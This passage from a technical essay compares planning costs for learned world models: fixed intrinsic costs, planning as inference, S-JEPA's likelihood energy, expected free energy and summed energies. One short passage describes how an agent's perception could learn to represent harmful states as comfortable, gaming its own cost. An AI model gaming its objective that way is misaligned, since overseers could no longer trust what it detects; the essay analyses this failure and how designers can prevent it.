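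### A fixed cost and a changing representation

Another commenter on Vendrov's post asked how a cost term could reliably refer to anything in the agent's world model, which may be "a shifting inscrutable mess". In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost takes its input from the perception module or the world model, both of which keep learning, while the intrinsic cost may not.

The problem is real, as a short calculation shows. Let f be the encoder, g the predictor and R any rotation of the latent space. Replace f(x) with Rf(x), and replace g(z, a) with R g(R⁻¹z, a), so that the predictor undoes the rotation, predicts as before and rotates the result. The prediction error becomes

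$$\|R\,g(R^{-1}R f(x), a) - R f(x')\|^2 = \|g(f(x), a) - f(x')\|^2$$

It is the same as before, because a rotation doesn't change distances. SIGReg doesn't favour one orientation either, since a standard Gaussian is the same in every direction. So nothing in the training objective fixes the orientation of the latents.

Suppose that a two-dimensional latent records how empty the battery is in its first component and excess heat in its second, and that the intrinsic cost is the first component. A cool robot with an empty battery has the latent (3, 0) and a cost of 3. If further training rotates the latent space by a quarter turn, the same robot has the latent (0, 3) and a cost of 0. An overheated robot with a full battery moves from (0, 3) to (−3, 0), so its cost falls from 0 to −3 and the agent now prefers overheating. Real training is unlikely to produce an exact rotation, but a smaller or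 less regular change would also alter what the fixed formula measures.

Distance to a goal doesn't have this problem. The planner encodes the goal image with the current encoder, so the goal's latent moves along with all the others and the distance stays the same. Existing planners get this practical advantage from their simple cost, and an intrinsic cost made of fixed formulas over latents would lose it.

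Engineers have several ways around this difficulty. They can stop training the encoder before they write the cost, but then the agent's perception can't improve. They can store labelled examples instead of a formula and refit the cost to them whenever the encoder changes, which keeps the examples immutable but not the cost function. Or they can define the cost on physical measurements, as LeCun does for force and battery charge. Planning then requires estimates of those measurements in predicted states, so this option needs a trained readout from latents to sensor values.

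Freezing the encoder might not be enough in LeCun's architecture, because the configurator also adjusts perception to extract what is relevant to the task. A robot configured to find a screw in a cluttered drawer may represent the people in the room poorly or not at all, and a guardrail that protects people would then have too little information to work. Such a guardrail needs perception of its own that the configurator can't adjust.

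LeCun notes that gradients of the energy can flow back into the perception module, for learning as well as for planning. Vendrov takes this as a hint that prediction alone may not train the world model. If the cost helped train perception, the encoder could lower the energy by representing painful states as comfortable ones. The intrinsic cost function would be unchanged, but the agent would no longer detect the states it was supposed to avoid. Designers can prevent this by blocking that gradient and training perception on prediction alone.

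The objection therefore rules out a fixed formula over latents that are still changing, but not every fixed cost. The workable versions fix the definition of discomfort and use a trained component for the measurements. This is fairly safe for battery charge, because comparing the readout with the real sensor reveals any error, and training can correct it. But no sensor measures whether a person nearby is in pain, so an error in that readout could persist unnoticed.

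## The view that the model's own prediction score can serve as the cost

LeCun keeps the cost separate from the world model, so somebody has to write or train it. But a predictive model already assigns a probability to every possible future. Several research groups plan with that probability, or write preferences as probabilities so that prediction and planning become one calculation. However, the future a model rates most probable may not be one that anybody wants.

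### Planning as inference

Call a whole sequence of states and actions a trajectory, τ. Let p₀(τ) be its probability when the agent acts from habit or at random, and let R(τ) be its total reward, which is the planning cost with the sign reversed. Dai and Du look for a new distribution q over trajectories that earns a high reward without straying far from p₀:

$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_q[R(\tau)] - T\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0)$$

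KL(q‖p₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q/p₀) under q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart, and the temperature T sets the price of moving. Putting both terms under one logarithm solves the problem:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R] - T\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0) = -T\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{q(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/T}}\right] = T\log Z - T\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

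$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{p_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/T}}{Z}$$

Z is the partition function and doesn't depend on q. The remaining term is never positive and reaches zero only at q = q*, so q* is the best distribution.

Suppose that under p₀ a robot takes a familiar route with probability 90% and a shorter one with probability 10%, and that their costs are 2 and 1. At T = 1, the familiar route still has a probability of 77% under q*. At T = 0.25, the shorter route has a probability of 86%. A high temperature keeps q* close to the robot's usual behaviour. Lowering T towards zero leads back to ordinary minimisation over the trajectories that p₀ allows, as with the Gibbs distribution.

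*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives the same formula in a different way. It gives each step a yes-or-no variable for whether the step was "optimal". The variable is yes with probability e^r, where r is the step's reward and is never above zero. Conditioning on a yes at every step multiplies the probability of each trajectory by e^R, which gives q* at T = 1. Finding a good plan is then the same kind of problem as inferring a cause from its effects, so any approximate inference method can serve as a planner.

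### Why the formula is too optimistic when outcomes are random

The distribution q* can change the probability of any event in a trajectory, including events the agent doesn't control. Suppose a gamble costs 0 with a 10% chance and 100 with a 90% chance, a safe action always costs 3, and p₀ picks each half the time. At T = 1, the gamble has a weight of 0.1 + 0.9e^(−100), or about 0.1, and the safe action has a weight of e^(−3), or about 0.05. The planner therefore gambles about two times out of three, although the gamble costs 90 on average. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 increases this to about 98% of the time.

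Levine traces the problem to the formula that inference uses to pass values back from the next state s′ to the action before it:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[e^{V(s')}\right]$$

V(s′) is the value of the next state, and Q(s, a) is the value of the action. Because of the exponential, one very good outcome can dominate the average even if it is improbable. The formula values the gamble at −2.3 and the safe action at −3.

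*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also explains the error by noting that exact inference replaces the true transition probabilities with ones biased towards favourable outcomes. In this example, it treats the lucky result as practically certain. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes exact inference as assuming that the next state will "conspire" to help.

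The usual remedy holds the transitions in q at their true probabilities and lets only the choice of actions vary. The logarithm of an average exponential then becomes a plain average, and the gamble's value drops to −90. Most planners don't have this problem because they predict a single future for each action sequence, but this also means they can't represent a gamble.

### A training loss that doubles as a planning cost

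In all of this work, the reward comes from outside the model. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (November 2026) instead takes the planning cost from the model's own training loss. Its system, S-JEPA, is a joint-embedding world model whose predictor learns by removing noise.

To train it, the researchers take the latent x of a frame a short time ahead and mix it with random noise ε:

$$x_k = \sqrt{\alpha_k}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_k}\,\varepsilon$$

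The noise level k runs from 1 to 1,000, and α_k falls from nearly one to nearly zero along the way. The network f receives the noisy latent, the recent frames c and the actions a, and it learns to output the clean x. Its loss is the squared error. To plan, S-JEPA puts the goal's latent g where the true future stood during training, and computes the same error for each candidate action sequence:

$$E(a \mid g) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left\| f(g_k, k \mid c, a) - g \right\|^2$$

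The λ_k are weights on the noise levels. To denoise a very noisy latent, the network has to rely on what it has learned to predict from c and a. If the actions tend to lead to the goal, that prediction helps it recover g. If they lead elsewhere, the prediction pulls the output towards a different future and the error is large.

The link to probability is exact in one direction. Let E_γ be the error at a single noise level, where γ = α/(1 − α) is the ratio of signal to noise. Then

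$$-\log p(g \mid c, a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\int_0^{\infty} E_{\gamma}(a \mid g)\, d\gamma + C$$

and C doesn't depend on the actions. The inequality comes from earlier work on diffusion models, the family of noise-removing networks behind most image generators, and S-JEPA's designers condition it on actions. An action sequence with a low integral therefore makes the goal fairly probable. The reverse doesn't follow unless the network is perfect, because the gap between the two sides can differ from one action sequence to the next.

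The planner approximates the integral by measuring the error at two noise levels, 500 and 800, with one random draw at each. On a simulated robot task, this approximation ranked candidates almost exactly as a much finer one did, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

When noise swamps the goal completely, the network has only c and a to go on, and its best guess is the average of the futures that they allow. The energy at that level becomes

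$$\left\| \mathbb{E}[x \mid c, a] - g \right\|^2$$

which is the distance between predicted latent and goal latent that other joint-embedding planners use. The hand-written cost is thus one end of a range. If an action sequence allows only a single Gaussian future of fixed spread, every noise level ranks the candidates just as that distance does. The energies can disagree when the same actions may lead to several different futures.

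At low noise levels, the network can copy the goal from the noisy latent, so it doesn't learn to use the actions. S-JEPA therefore draws half of its training examples from the noisiest 30% of levels. On PushT, a simulated block-pushing task, its energy had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the actual final distance from the goal across random action sequences. A network that predicted the noise instead of the clean latent, and trained on all levels equally, reached 0.25 at best.

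### Two outcomes and one goal

Suppose the goal is position 3 on a line. Action a leads to +3 or −3 with equal chance, and action b always leads to 1. The average outcome of a is 0, which never occurs, so the squared distance from the average outcome to the goal is 9 for a and 4 for b. A planner that minimizes this distance chooses b, which never reaches the goal, even though a reaches it half the time.

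If each outcome is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, the density at the goal is about 0.4 for a, half the height of a full Gaussian peak. The density for b is about 0.0003, so a planner that maximises likelihood chooses a.

The ranking of a and b by S-JEPA's energy reverses as the noise grows. With a perfect network and noise of standard deviation 0.5, the energy is about 0.06 for a and 1.06 for b. With a standard deviation of 10, it is about 8.2 for a and 4.0 for b, already close to the plain distance values of 9 and 4.

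Which ranking is right depends on how the task penalises a miss. If only reaching the goal counts, a is clearly better. If the cost is the squared distance from the goal, b is better, with an average cost of 4 compared with 18 for a. Taking the logarithm of the goal's likelihood is the same operation as Levine's optimistic formula with a reward that falls with the squared distance from the goal. This is appropriate when the agent should only maximise its chance of success, but it is a mistake when the size of a miss matters.

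### A simulated arm, a hidden door and a real arm

The largest test used CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles blocks, a drawer, a slider and switches on a table. The researchers reset the simulator to the start of each of 1,011 recorded segments and gave the planner 360 simulator steps to complete the task. The goal was either the segment's last frame, seen from two cameras, or only the written instruction. As a baseline, they trained an ordinary regression predictor with the same architecture, encoder, data and training budget, and used latent distance to plan with it. They also trained versions that predict up to 2 seconds ahead instead of 0.5.

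| Predictor and cost | Goal | Trained to 0.5 s | Trained to 2 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression, latent distance | image | 27% | 31% |
| S-JEPA at its high-noise limit | image | 32% | not reported |
| S-JEPA, full energy | image | 46% | 57% |
| S-JEPA, full energy | instruction | 52% | 63% |

The second and third rows use the same network, so the 14-point difference comes from the lower noise levels alone. Consistent with the theory, the full energy gained 22 points in the one-third of segments where the network's sampled futures differed most, compared with 4 points in the one-third where they differed least.

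The paper's headline comparison of 63% against 31% combines the effects of a better cost and a different kind of goal. When both sides use a goal image, the figures are 57% and 31%, which is still a large gain. Replaying the recorded actions at the planner's speed succeeded in only 68% of segments, so there was little room to improve on 63%. Longer tasks remain hard. On CALVIN's official chains of five instructions, S-JEPA completed 1.43 instructions on average and finished all five in 10% of chains.

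A second experiment resembles the two-outcome example. A wall has two door slots that look alike, and in each episode one of them is blocked at random. The goal lies just past the wall, halfway between the slots. An agent that heads for a slot may get through or end up against the wall, and the average of those two outcomes is further from the goal than the spot directly across the wall from the goal.

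The full energy reached the goal in 43 of 50 trials, compared with 21 for the same network at its high-noise limit and 19 for the DINO-WM planner, which uses latent distance. Of DINO-WM's 31 failures, 24 ended against the wall opposite the goal, as the averaging argument predicts. When the researchers made one slot always open, both of S-JEPA's costs reached 90% success. The full energy's lead over the high-noise limit grew to 12, 31 and 44 points as the chance that this slot was open fell to 90%, 70% and 50%. These results are direct evidence for the theory, although the environment has only one hidden fact with two possible values.

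The researchers then tested the planners on a real six-joint arm. They trained the predictor on 29,500 recorded robot episodes, fine-tuned it on 200 trajectories from the arm, and ran 20 trials of each of five tasks, such as opening a drawer and picking up an object. A judge who didn't know which planner was running scored the videos. Given a goal image, the planner using S-JEPA's energy completed 85 of 100 trials, and the planner using latent distance completed 60. Given a typed instruction, the planner using the energy completed 94.

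Part of the appeal is speed, since the planner needs no step-by-step rollout. With a navigation model that other researchers had released, planning with the energy took 4.5 seconds per trajectory, compared with 188 for the official planner, and its error was almost as low. The model needed no further training.

### What the goal's likelihood leaves out

Suppose position −3 in the example is the bottom of a cliff. The likelihood of the goal under action a is still about 0.40, because the formula evaluates the predicted distribution only at the goal. A third action, c, has a 49% chance of reaching the goal and otherwise leaves the cart at 0. Its likelihood is 0.39, so a planner that maximises likelihood still chooses a, even though a has a 50% chance of sending the cart over the cliff and is only one percentage point more likely to reach the goal.

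Distance to the average outcome would rule out a, but only by luck, since a would have the same cost of 9 if −3 were a soft landing. The wall experiment couldn't expose this weakness because running into a closed door did the agent no harm. A designer can add a separate energy for the cliff, but then somebody has to specify it, and the model's prediction score is no longer the whole cost.

### Preferences as a probability distribution

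Active inference, a theory of perception and action that grew out of Karl Friston's work in neuroscience, can handle the cliff because it attaches a preference to every outcome and not just to one goal. The agent has a predictive model and, separately, a preference distribution p̂ that gives high probability to outcomes it should bring about. It then chooses the plan u with the lowest expected free energy. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, define this as

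$$G(u) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\left(q(x \mid u)\,\|\,\hat{p}(x)\right)}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\left[H(y \mid x, \theta)\right]}_{\text{ambiguity}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(q(\theta \mid y, x)\,\|\,q(\theta \mid x)\right)\right]}_{\text{novelty}}$$

where x stands for the future states, y for the observations and θ for the parameters of the model. Risk measures how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the average entropy H of the observations, so it is high in states where the agent couldn't tell what it would see. Novelty is the amount that the observations should teach the agent about its model, and it lowers the score.

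The risk term alone is enough for the cliff. Let p̂ be 0.9 at position 3, 0.099 at position 1 and 0.001 at −3, and ignore the small spread of the outcomes. The risk of a is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.001} \approx 2.8$$

and the risk of b is log(1/0.099), about 2.3, so the agent takes the certain but imperfect outcome. If −3 is no worse than position 1, so that both have a preference of 0.05, the risk of a falls to about 0.9, the risk of b rises to 3.0, and the agent gambles. The ranking now depends on how bad the failure is, which the goal's likelihood ignored. But a person had to supply the 0.001.

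### The temperature as an exchange rate

If a designer already has a reward r(y) for each observation, the natural preference distribution is

$$\hat{p}(y) \propto e^{r(y)/T}$$

Apart from constants, the cost of a step is then −r/T minus the expected information gain. Multiplying by T doesn't change which plan is best, and it gives

$$-r(y) - T \times \text{information gain}$$

The temperature is therefore the amount of reward the agent will give up for one nat of information (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). Suppose one plan earns a reward of 2 and teaches the agent nothing, while another earns 1 and yields 0.5 nats. At T = 1 the costs are −2 and −1.5, so the agent chooses the first plan. The costs are equal at T = 2, and at T = 4 they are −2 and −3, so the agent explores by choosing the second plan.

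In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) acknowledge that choosing the temperature is the same as choosing the weight of a bonus, although supporters of active inference often present active inference as a way to explore without a hand-tuned bonus. The theory adds a common unit for the two terms.

### Tests in learned world models

Nuijten and de Vries also tested whether an agent can plan this way while learning its world model from scratch. The agent plans by gradient descent through neural networks whose last layer includes a measure of its own uncertainty, so a formula gives the information gain directly. The researchers fix the transitions to the model's predictions to prevent the optimism described earlier. They define the preference on observations, not latents, so it keeps its meaning when the representation changes.

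In the four tasks, all standard control problems, the agent has to swing up a pendulum, a two-link arm (the acrobot) or a pole on a cart, or drive an underpowered car up a hill. The reward is flat except near the goal, so it can't guide the agent until the agent has been there. The strongest competitor was PETS, a planner that uses several networks, with an exploration bonus that the researchers tuned for each task. The table shows the share of time in the goal region during the tenth episode, averaged over ten runs.

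| Task | Full agent | Without information gain | PETS with tuned bonus | Random actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |

On the pendulum and the acrobot, the agent had some success, but only with information gain. Without it, every plan the agent could imagine had the same cost, so it stayed near its starting point. Information gain was unnecessary on the cart-pole because random movements often swing the pole upright. The mountain-car figures are a poor measure of skill because a car that drives past the hilltop stays in the goal region by itself.

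The researchers varied the temperature on three tasks, and the same agent succeeded in every run at values from 0.1 to 1. At T = 10, some agents kept exploring and never settled, and only four of six runs succeeded on the pendulum and two of six on the cart-pole. The researchers expect the right temperature to change on larger problems, because information gain grows with the number of dimensions and the preference doesn't.

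In *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used LeWorldModel, a compact joint-embedding model, and froze it after training, which meant that exploration could not improve it. They planned by minimising the squared distance to the goal minus β times the disagreement among four randomised predictions, so a positive β rewards uncertain plans. With β = 10, success fell on all four tasks, by 3.5 to 54.7 percentage points, and with β = 50 it fell by up to 78. Penalising disagreement raised success by 1 to 3 points on three of the tasks at selected weights, but strong penalties greatly reduced it on the fourth.

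These losses make sense, because a frozen model can't learn from what the agent discovers. Disagreement also only roughly approximates information gain, so the test isn't evidence against expected free energy in general.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed all training episodes that entered one corner of a two-room maze, then set goals in that corner. When the predictor could update itself during the test, success rose from 37% to 56% for one version of the model and from 44% to 63% for another. Updates with shuffled, mostly wrong targets also raised success, to 46% and 56%, so learning the correct dynamics explains only about half of the first improvement and less of the second. The agents weren't seeking information, but the result shows that new data can help a planner, which is what makes seeking it worthwhile.

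### Probable and desirable

The basic objection to this approach is that a prediction score measures what will happen, not whether it is good. An agent that only minimised its own surprise could find a dark, quiet room and stay there, and that plan would get an excellent score from a compatibility energy.

S-JEPA avoids this mistake because it scores how probable a goal that a person has chosen is under each action sequence, rather than how probable a future is in general. The loss has the same formula in training and in planning, but planning replaces the observed future with the goal, and this introduces the preference. Active inference makes the separation between prediction and preference explicit. Nuijten and colleagues write the predictive model and the preference distribution as separate factors, and the agent doesn't have to prefer what it expects.

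The reply works, but most of the objection still stands. If p̂ is proportional to e^(r/T), then −log p̂ is −r/T plus a constant, which is a planning cost in different notation. In Nuijten and de Vries, the researchers supply the reward function and the agent learns everything else. Prediction can replace the hand-written distance to a goal, and an agent can use it to decide what is worth finding out, but it doesn't supply the goal.

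Plausibility can still be useful to a planner. In all ten trials where the real arm's goal image showed an object that wasn't on the table, the energy of every plan stayed high and the arm didn't move. A planner that only minimizes distance always selects a plan, even when the goal is impossible.

But plausibility can also replace preference unintentionally. When the goal is further ahead than the predictor was trained to predict, no action sequence makes the goal likely, so S-JEPA's energy varies mainly with how predictable each future is. With a goal 2 seconds away, the predictor trained up to 0.5 seconds ranked the demonstrated action no better than chance, and on the real arm it completed 3 of 10 trials, while the one trained up to 2 seconds completed 9.

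The problem is subtler with typed instructions. S-JEPA turns an instruction into a goal by sampling a latent from its own predictions, which it learned from recordings of people carrying out similar instructions. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* attributes the higher success with instructions to these goals being states that are reachable under the model. The goals are also typical results of what people did in the recordings. If those people usually knocked over a block while opening the drawer, the sampled goal for "open the drawer" would probably include a fallen block, and the planner would score a state with the block upright as a worse match.

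## The view that costs should be learned apart and added when planning

If the goal sampled for "open the drawer" includes a fallen block, a person could correct it by adding a second energy that is low when the blocks stand upright. Dai and Du describe planning in general this way in their December 2026 tutorial. Separately trained models and hand-written costs each contribute an energy, and the planner adds those the task needs. It can then handle a new task by adding a different set of energies, without a new model.

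### And, or and not

Suppose A is a set of acceptable plans, such as those that avoid a wall, and its energy E_A is 0 for plans in A and a large number C for all others. Let B be another such set, with energy E_B. Logical operations on the sets then become arithmetic on the energies.

| Requirement | Energy | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | E_A + E_B | 0 for plans in both sets, at least C for the rest |
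| A or B | −log(e^(−E_A) + e^(−E_B)) | 0 or slightly less for plans in either set, C − log 2 for the rest |
| B but not A | E_B − E_A + C | 0 for plans in B and outside A, at least C for the rest |

The formula for "or" is a soft minimum, which differs from the lower of the two energies by at most log 2 (about 0.69). "Not" needs a second set because "anywhere except near the wall" covers an unbounded region and gives the planner no specific target. Each result is also an energy, so designers can nest the operations. *Compositional Visual Generation and Inference with Energy Based Models* (2020) applied them to pictures of faces, for example by adding separately trained energies for "male", "smiling" and "black hair".

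Learning costs separately can greatly reduce the training data needed. For five attributes with four values each, a single model needs training data covering enough of the 1,024 combinations, while separate models need data covering only the 20 attribute values. The sum of the separate models can also produce combinations that never occurred in training.

Trained energies have slopes and bumps instead of two flat levels, and this affects some operations more than others. Adding a constant to one energy doesn't affect where samples land under a sum, but it does under a soft minimum. If two energies would each attract half of the samples, adding 3 to one of them cuts its share to about 5%. *Energy Generative Modeling* (2026) combined two trained energies over a plane, and the soft minimum ("or") leaned slightly towards one of them because of a small mismatch in their constants. Subtraction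 worked well in the same test. With 0.35E_A subtracted from E_B, 4,973 of 5,000 samples landed near the low points of B and none near those of A. But the subtracted weight has to stay small. If E_B = x²/2 and E_A = (x − 1)²/2, subtracting 2E_A from E_B gives an energy that falls without limit as x grows.

### When a sum is the correct joint energy

Dai and Du use Bayes' rule to work out when addition is exact. Let E(x) be the energy of plans in general, and let E(x | c_i) be the energy that a model learns from plans that meet condition c_i. If the conditions are conditionally independent given x, then, up to a constant,

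$$E(x \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) = E(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( E(x \mid c_i) - E(x) \right)$$

Conditional independence means that, once the plan is known, learning that it meets one condition gives no further information about the others. This always holds when the plan determines whether each condition is met, as a path determines which obstacles it hits. It fails when the conditions share a hidden cause. Suppose two passengers must approve a route, and the second always copies the first. If the first approves one route with probability 50% and another with probability 90%, the second route is 1.8 times as likely to get both approvals. Adding the two energies gives a ratio of 3.24, because it counts the first passenger's opinion twice.

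The formula also counts the general energy E(x) only once, whereas a plain sum of the learned energies counts it once for each model. Suppose habit keeps a robot near position 0, with energy x²/2, and each of two conditions favours position 2, with energy (x − 2)²/2. A model trained on one condition learns the sum of the habit and condition energies, which has its minimum at 1. Adding two such models counts habit twice, so the minimum stays at 1, while the correct joint energy, x²/2 + (x − 2)², has its minimum at 1.33.

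Even if the energies are independent, each must be accurate where their sum is low. An energy for carrying a full cup may have been learned from people who walked slowly, and one for arriving on time from people who hurried with empty hands. Their sum favours brisk walking with a full cup. Such new combinations are a benefit of adding energies, but the energies may be unreliable for them because neither dataset contains them.

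### The energy of a trajectory

For planning, the sum runs over a whole trajectory τ of states s_t and actions a_t that ends in state s_H. With the planning costs written as c, and the cost of the final state as c_g, Dai and Du's trajectory energy is

$$E(\tau) = \sum_t \left( d_t + b_t + \frac{c(s_t, a_t)}{T} \right) + \frac{c_g(s_H)}{T}$$

$$d_t = -\log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad b_t = -\log \pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)$$

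The dynamics term d_t is high when the next state is improbable after the action, and the behaviour term b_t is high when the action is unusual in the current state.

The whole sum is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the distribution q* from planning as inference. The dynamics can come from a simulator or recorded interactions, the behaviour prior π₀ from demonstrations, and the costs and goal from whoever sets the task. An obstacle adds one more cost to every state.

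The sum puts plausibility and desirability on one scale, so a planner can trade one for the other. In the cart example, a move of 2 from position 0 takes the cart to position 2, but its goal is at position 3. If the planner is free to choose the next state s′, it minimises (s′ − 2)² + (s′ − 3)² and chooses 2.5, so the plan relies on the cart going half a unit further than it will. Most of the planners described so far avoid this by computing each state from the action, which amounts to giving impossible transitions an infinite energy.

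### From transition energies to 256 robots

Du, Lin and Mordatch (2019), in *Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, built an early planner of this kind. They trained a network to give low energy to pairs of successive states that a robot could actually produce, and they planned by minimising

$$\sum_{t} E(s_t, s_{t+1}) + \|s_T - g\|^2$$

where g is the goal and s_T the last planned state. The planner searches over states alone, and a separate inverse dynamics model works out which action leads from each state to the next. This leaves room for wishful transitions like the cart's. The robot therefore follows a plan only until the real states deviate too far from the planned ones, and then plans again. Training raises the energy of the planned transitions that the robot attempted and lowers that of the transitions that really happened.

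The baseline was an ordinary network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. On a simulated seven-joint Sawyer arm, the score was the sum of negative distances to the target, so values nearer zero are better. When both models learned while acting, the energy-based planner scored −3,782 and the ordinary network −9,360. With training data collected in advance, the gap was much smaller, at −4,438 against −5,041, and in a maze the ordinary network did slightly better. The energy-based planner used an exact inverse dynamics model, but with a learned one it still scored −4,694. In a separate task with an obstacle that neither model had seen in training, the energy-based planner scored −61.94 and the ordinary network −81.24.

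Most of the benefit therefore came from learning while acting, which Du and colleagues attribute partly to exploration. The energies of transitions the robot had never tried were arbitrary and kept changing, so planning led the robot into new regions, where it gathered data. These errors are useful during training, but a robot that still had them afterwards would make bad plans.

Diffuser, from 2022, learns the dynamics and the behaviour prior together. It trains a diffusion model on recorded trajectories of states and actions, then generates a plan by removing noise from a random one. At every noise level, it adds the gradient of a learned estimate of the plan's return and holds the start and goal states fixed. This keeps the plan close to behaviour that the data support. However, a designer cannot replace the dynamics without also replacing the behaviour prior.

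*Potential Based Diffusion Motion Planning* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2024) represents obstacles as learned energies. In older potential-based planning, engineers write one formula that attracts the robot to its goal and others that repel it from obstacles, and the robot often gets stuck in a local minimum. Luo and colleagues instead train an energy function over entire paths, using solved planning problems. In two-dimensional mazes, a single learned energy solved every test problem, whether the maze had six convex obstacles or seven concave ones. A planner with hand-written potentials solved 65% of the convex problems and 28% of the concave ones.

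To handle more obstacles than the training problems had, the planner splits them into overlapping groups and adds the path energies for the groups. With this method, a model trained on six obstacles found collision-free paths around as many as eleven. The sum is exact if the constraints are independent, and the researchers show that this holds when the valid paths are uniformly distributed. A flat prior only adds a constant, so counting it several times doesn't change how the paths rank. For other path distributions, the sum is an approximation. The computation grows in proportion to the number of energies.

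Diffusion planners introduce a subtler error. They add gradients at each noise level, but adding noise before combining distributions gives a different result from adding it afterward. Multiplying two Gaussians with variance 1 gives a variance of 0.5, and adding noise with variance 1 then raises it to 1.5. If the noise is added first, as in these planners, each variance is 2 and the product has a variance of 1. Dai and Du therefore recommend extra sampling steps on the summed energy.

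Energies can also join successive parts of a plan. In *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning*, Sun, Mishra and colleagues (2026) train on short clips and plan much longer routes, which they cover with overlapping chunks. A network predicts the states in each chunk from the states at its two ends. The chunk's energy is the squared distance between the planned states and this prediction, and the route's energy is the sum of the chunks' energies.

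The gradient of a chunk's energy has two parts. One moves the planned states towards the prediction, and the other moves the ends of the chunk so that the prediction fits the planned states better. Earlier "stitching" methods average or overwrite the overlaps between chunks and leave out the second part. Sun and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the resulting updates aren't the gradient of any function, so they don't minimise any total energy. In a toy problem where every valid route stays either high or low, stitched routes often jumped between the two.

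In the largest simulated mazes, a point robot planning with the summed energy reached the goal in 84% of trials, compared with 77% for the stitching method CompDiffuser. A four-legged robot reached it in 82% of trials with the summed energy and 72% with CompDiffuser, but its results varied by 6 to 9 points between training runs, so the summed energy's advantage there is less certain. Both methods took 8 seconds per trial with the point robot, but with the four-legged robot the summed energy took 25 seconds and CompDiffuser took 17. All the energies in this sum measure plausibility, and the start and goal are fixed. The result therefore supports adding energies of this kind but doesn't test whether several preferences can be added together.

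With many robots, plain addition does noticeably worse than a learned combination. *Akule* (Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026) starts from a diffusion planner for a single robot and trains a second network to correct its plan when another robot is nearby. One more network decides which pairs of robots need a correction, and another gives each correction a weight that depends on the rest of the team. The weight can be negative, which reverses the correction. A conventional search then repairs any remaining collisions.

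In a crowded task where 28 robots exchange positions, the learned weights left 32.1 conflicts per scene for the search to repair, compared with 94.2 when the corrections were added with equal weights. None of the seven constant weights the researchers tried beat 1, so the problem wasn't simply that the corrections were too strong or too weak. Two corrections that are each right for a pair of robots may together push one robot into a third. Both versions solved every scene, but repairs took 23 seconds with the learned weights and 44 with equal weights. A version trained for larger teams solved 8 of 10 scenes with 256 robots.

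Akule keeps the reusable parts but adds corrections to a denoising step instead of adding energies, and its weights change as the plans change. In general, such updates don't lower any single energy, which is the defect that Sun and colleagues found in stitching. The good results of Vora and colleagues suggest that a practical planner can work well despite this defect when a later search checks the plan.

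### No common scale

The examples so far mostly involve requirements that a plan can meet together. When requirements conflict, the result depends on how steep each energy is. Suppose one energy is lowest at position 0 and another at position 4:

$$E(x) = \frac{x^2}{2} + w\,\frac{(x-4)^2}{2}$$

Setting the slope x + w(x − 4) to zero puts the minimum at

$$x^* = \frac{4w}{1+w}$$

Raising w from 1 to 4 moves the planner's choice from 2 to 3.2, even though multiplying the second energy by 4 doesn't change how that energy ranks any two positions.

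Training often doesn't determine an energy's scale. A hinge loss with a margin of 1 is zero whether the correct answer beats the best wrong one by 1 or by 100, so two successful training runs can produce energies of very different steepness. Someone therefore has to choose the weights when combining energies, as Dai and Du point out.

Maximum likelihood fixes the scale by making differences in energy equal to differences in log-probability, but that scale is wrong for preferences because it measures consistency rather than importance. A Gaussian with standard deviation σ has the energy (x − μ)²/(2σ²), so halving σ multiplies the energy by 4. If the demonstrators were twice as consistent about position 4 as about position 0, minimizing the sum of the two energies would put the plan at 3.2. People can be consistent about something trivial, such as which side of a corridor they walk on, and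 vary a lot in how they do something important.

A compromise can also meet none of the requirements. Suppose a plan must end within 1 of position 0 to meet one requirement and within 1 of position 4 to meet the other. For any w between 1/3 and 3, the minimum lies between 1 and 3, so the plan meets neither. *Energy Generative Modeling* reports the same effect with trained energies. When two energies had no low point in common, samples from their sum gathered on a ring of compromise locations. In the example above, the soft minimum would have sent the planner close to 0 or 4, which is better if meeting one requirement is worth something. The person who sets the task has to decide whether the requirements are joined by "and" or "or", because the energies don't contain that information.

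Diffusion planners face the scale problem during planning, because a single weight usually sets how strongly the costs pull against the learned prior. A low weight leaves collisions in the plan, while a high one makes the path jerky and unlike anything in the training data. *Trajectory-Optimization Proximal Guidance for ADMM-Decoupled Motion Planning Diffusion* (Liu, Nakamura and Duan, 2026) reduces this problem by keeping two copies of the trajectory, one that follows the diffusion prior and one that lowers the costs. At every step, the method uses a running record of the differences between the copies to pull them together.

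On a simulated arm with four joints, planning with multiple trajectories produced valid plans 79% of the time, compared with 61% for a planner that used the same prior and costs but only one trajectory. The plans also stayed closer to the prior. The method produced more valid plans on five of the six tasks, but on the easiest, a point moving in two dimensions, the share fell from 99% to 96%.

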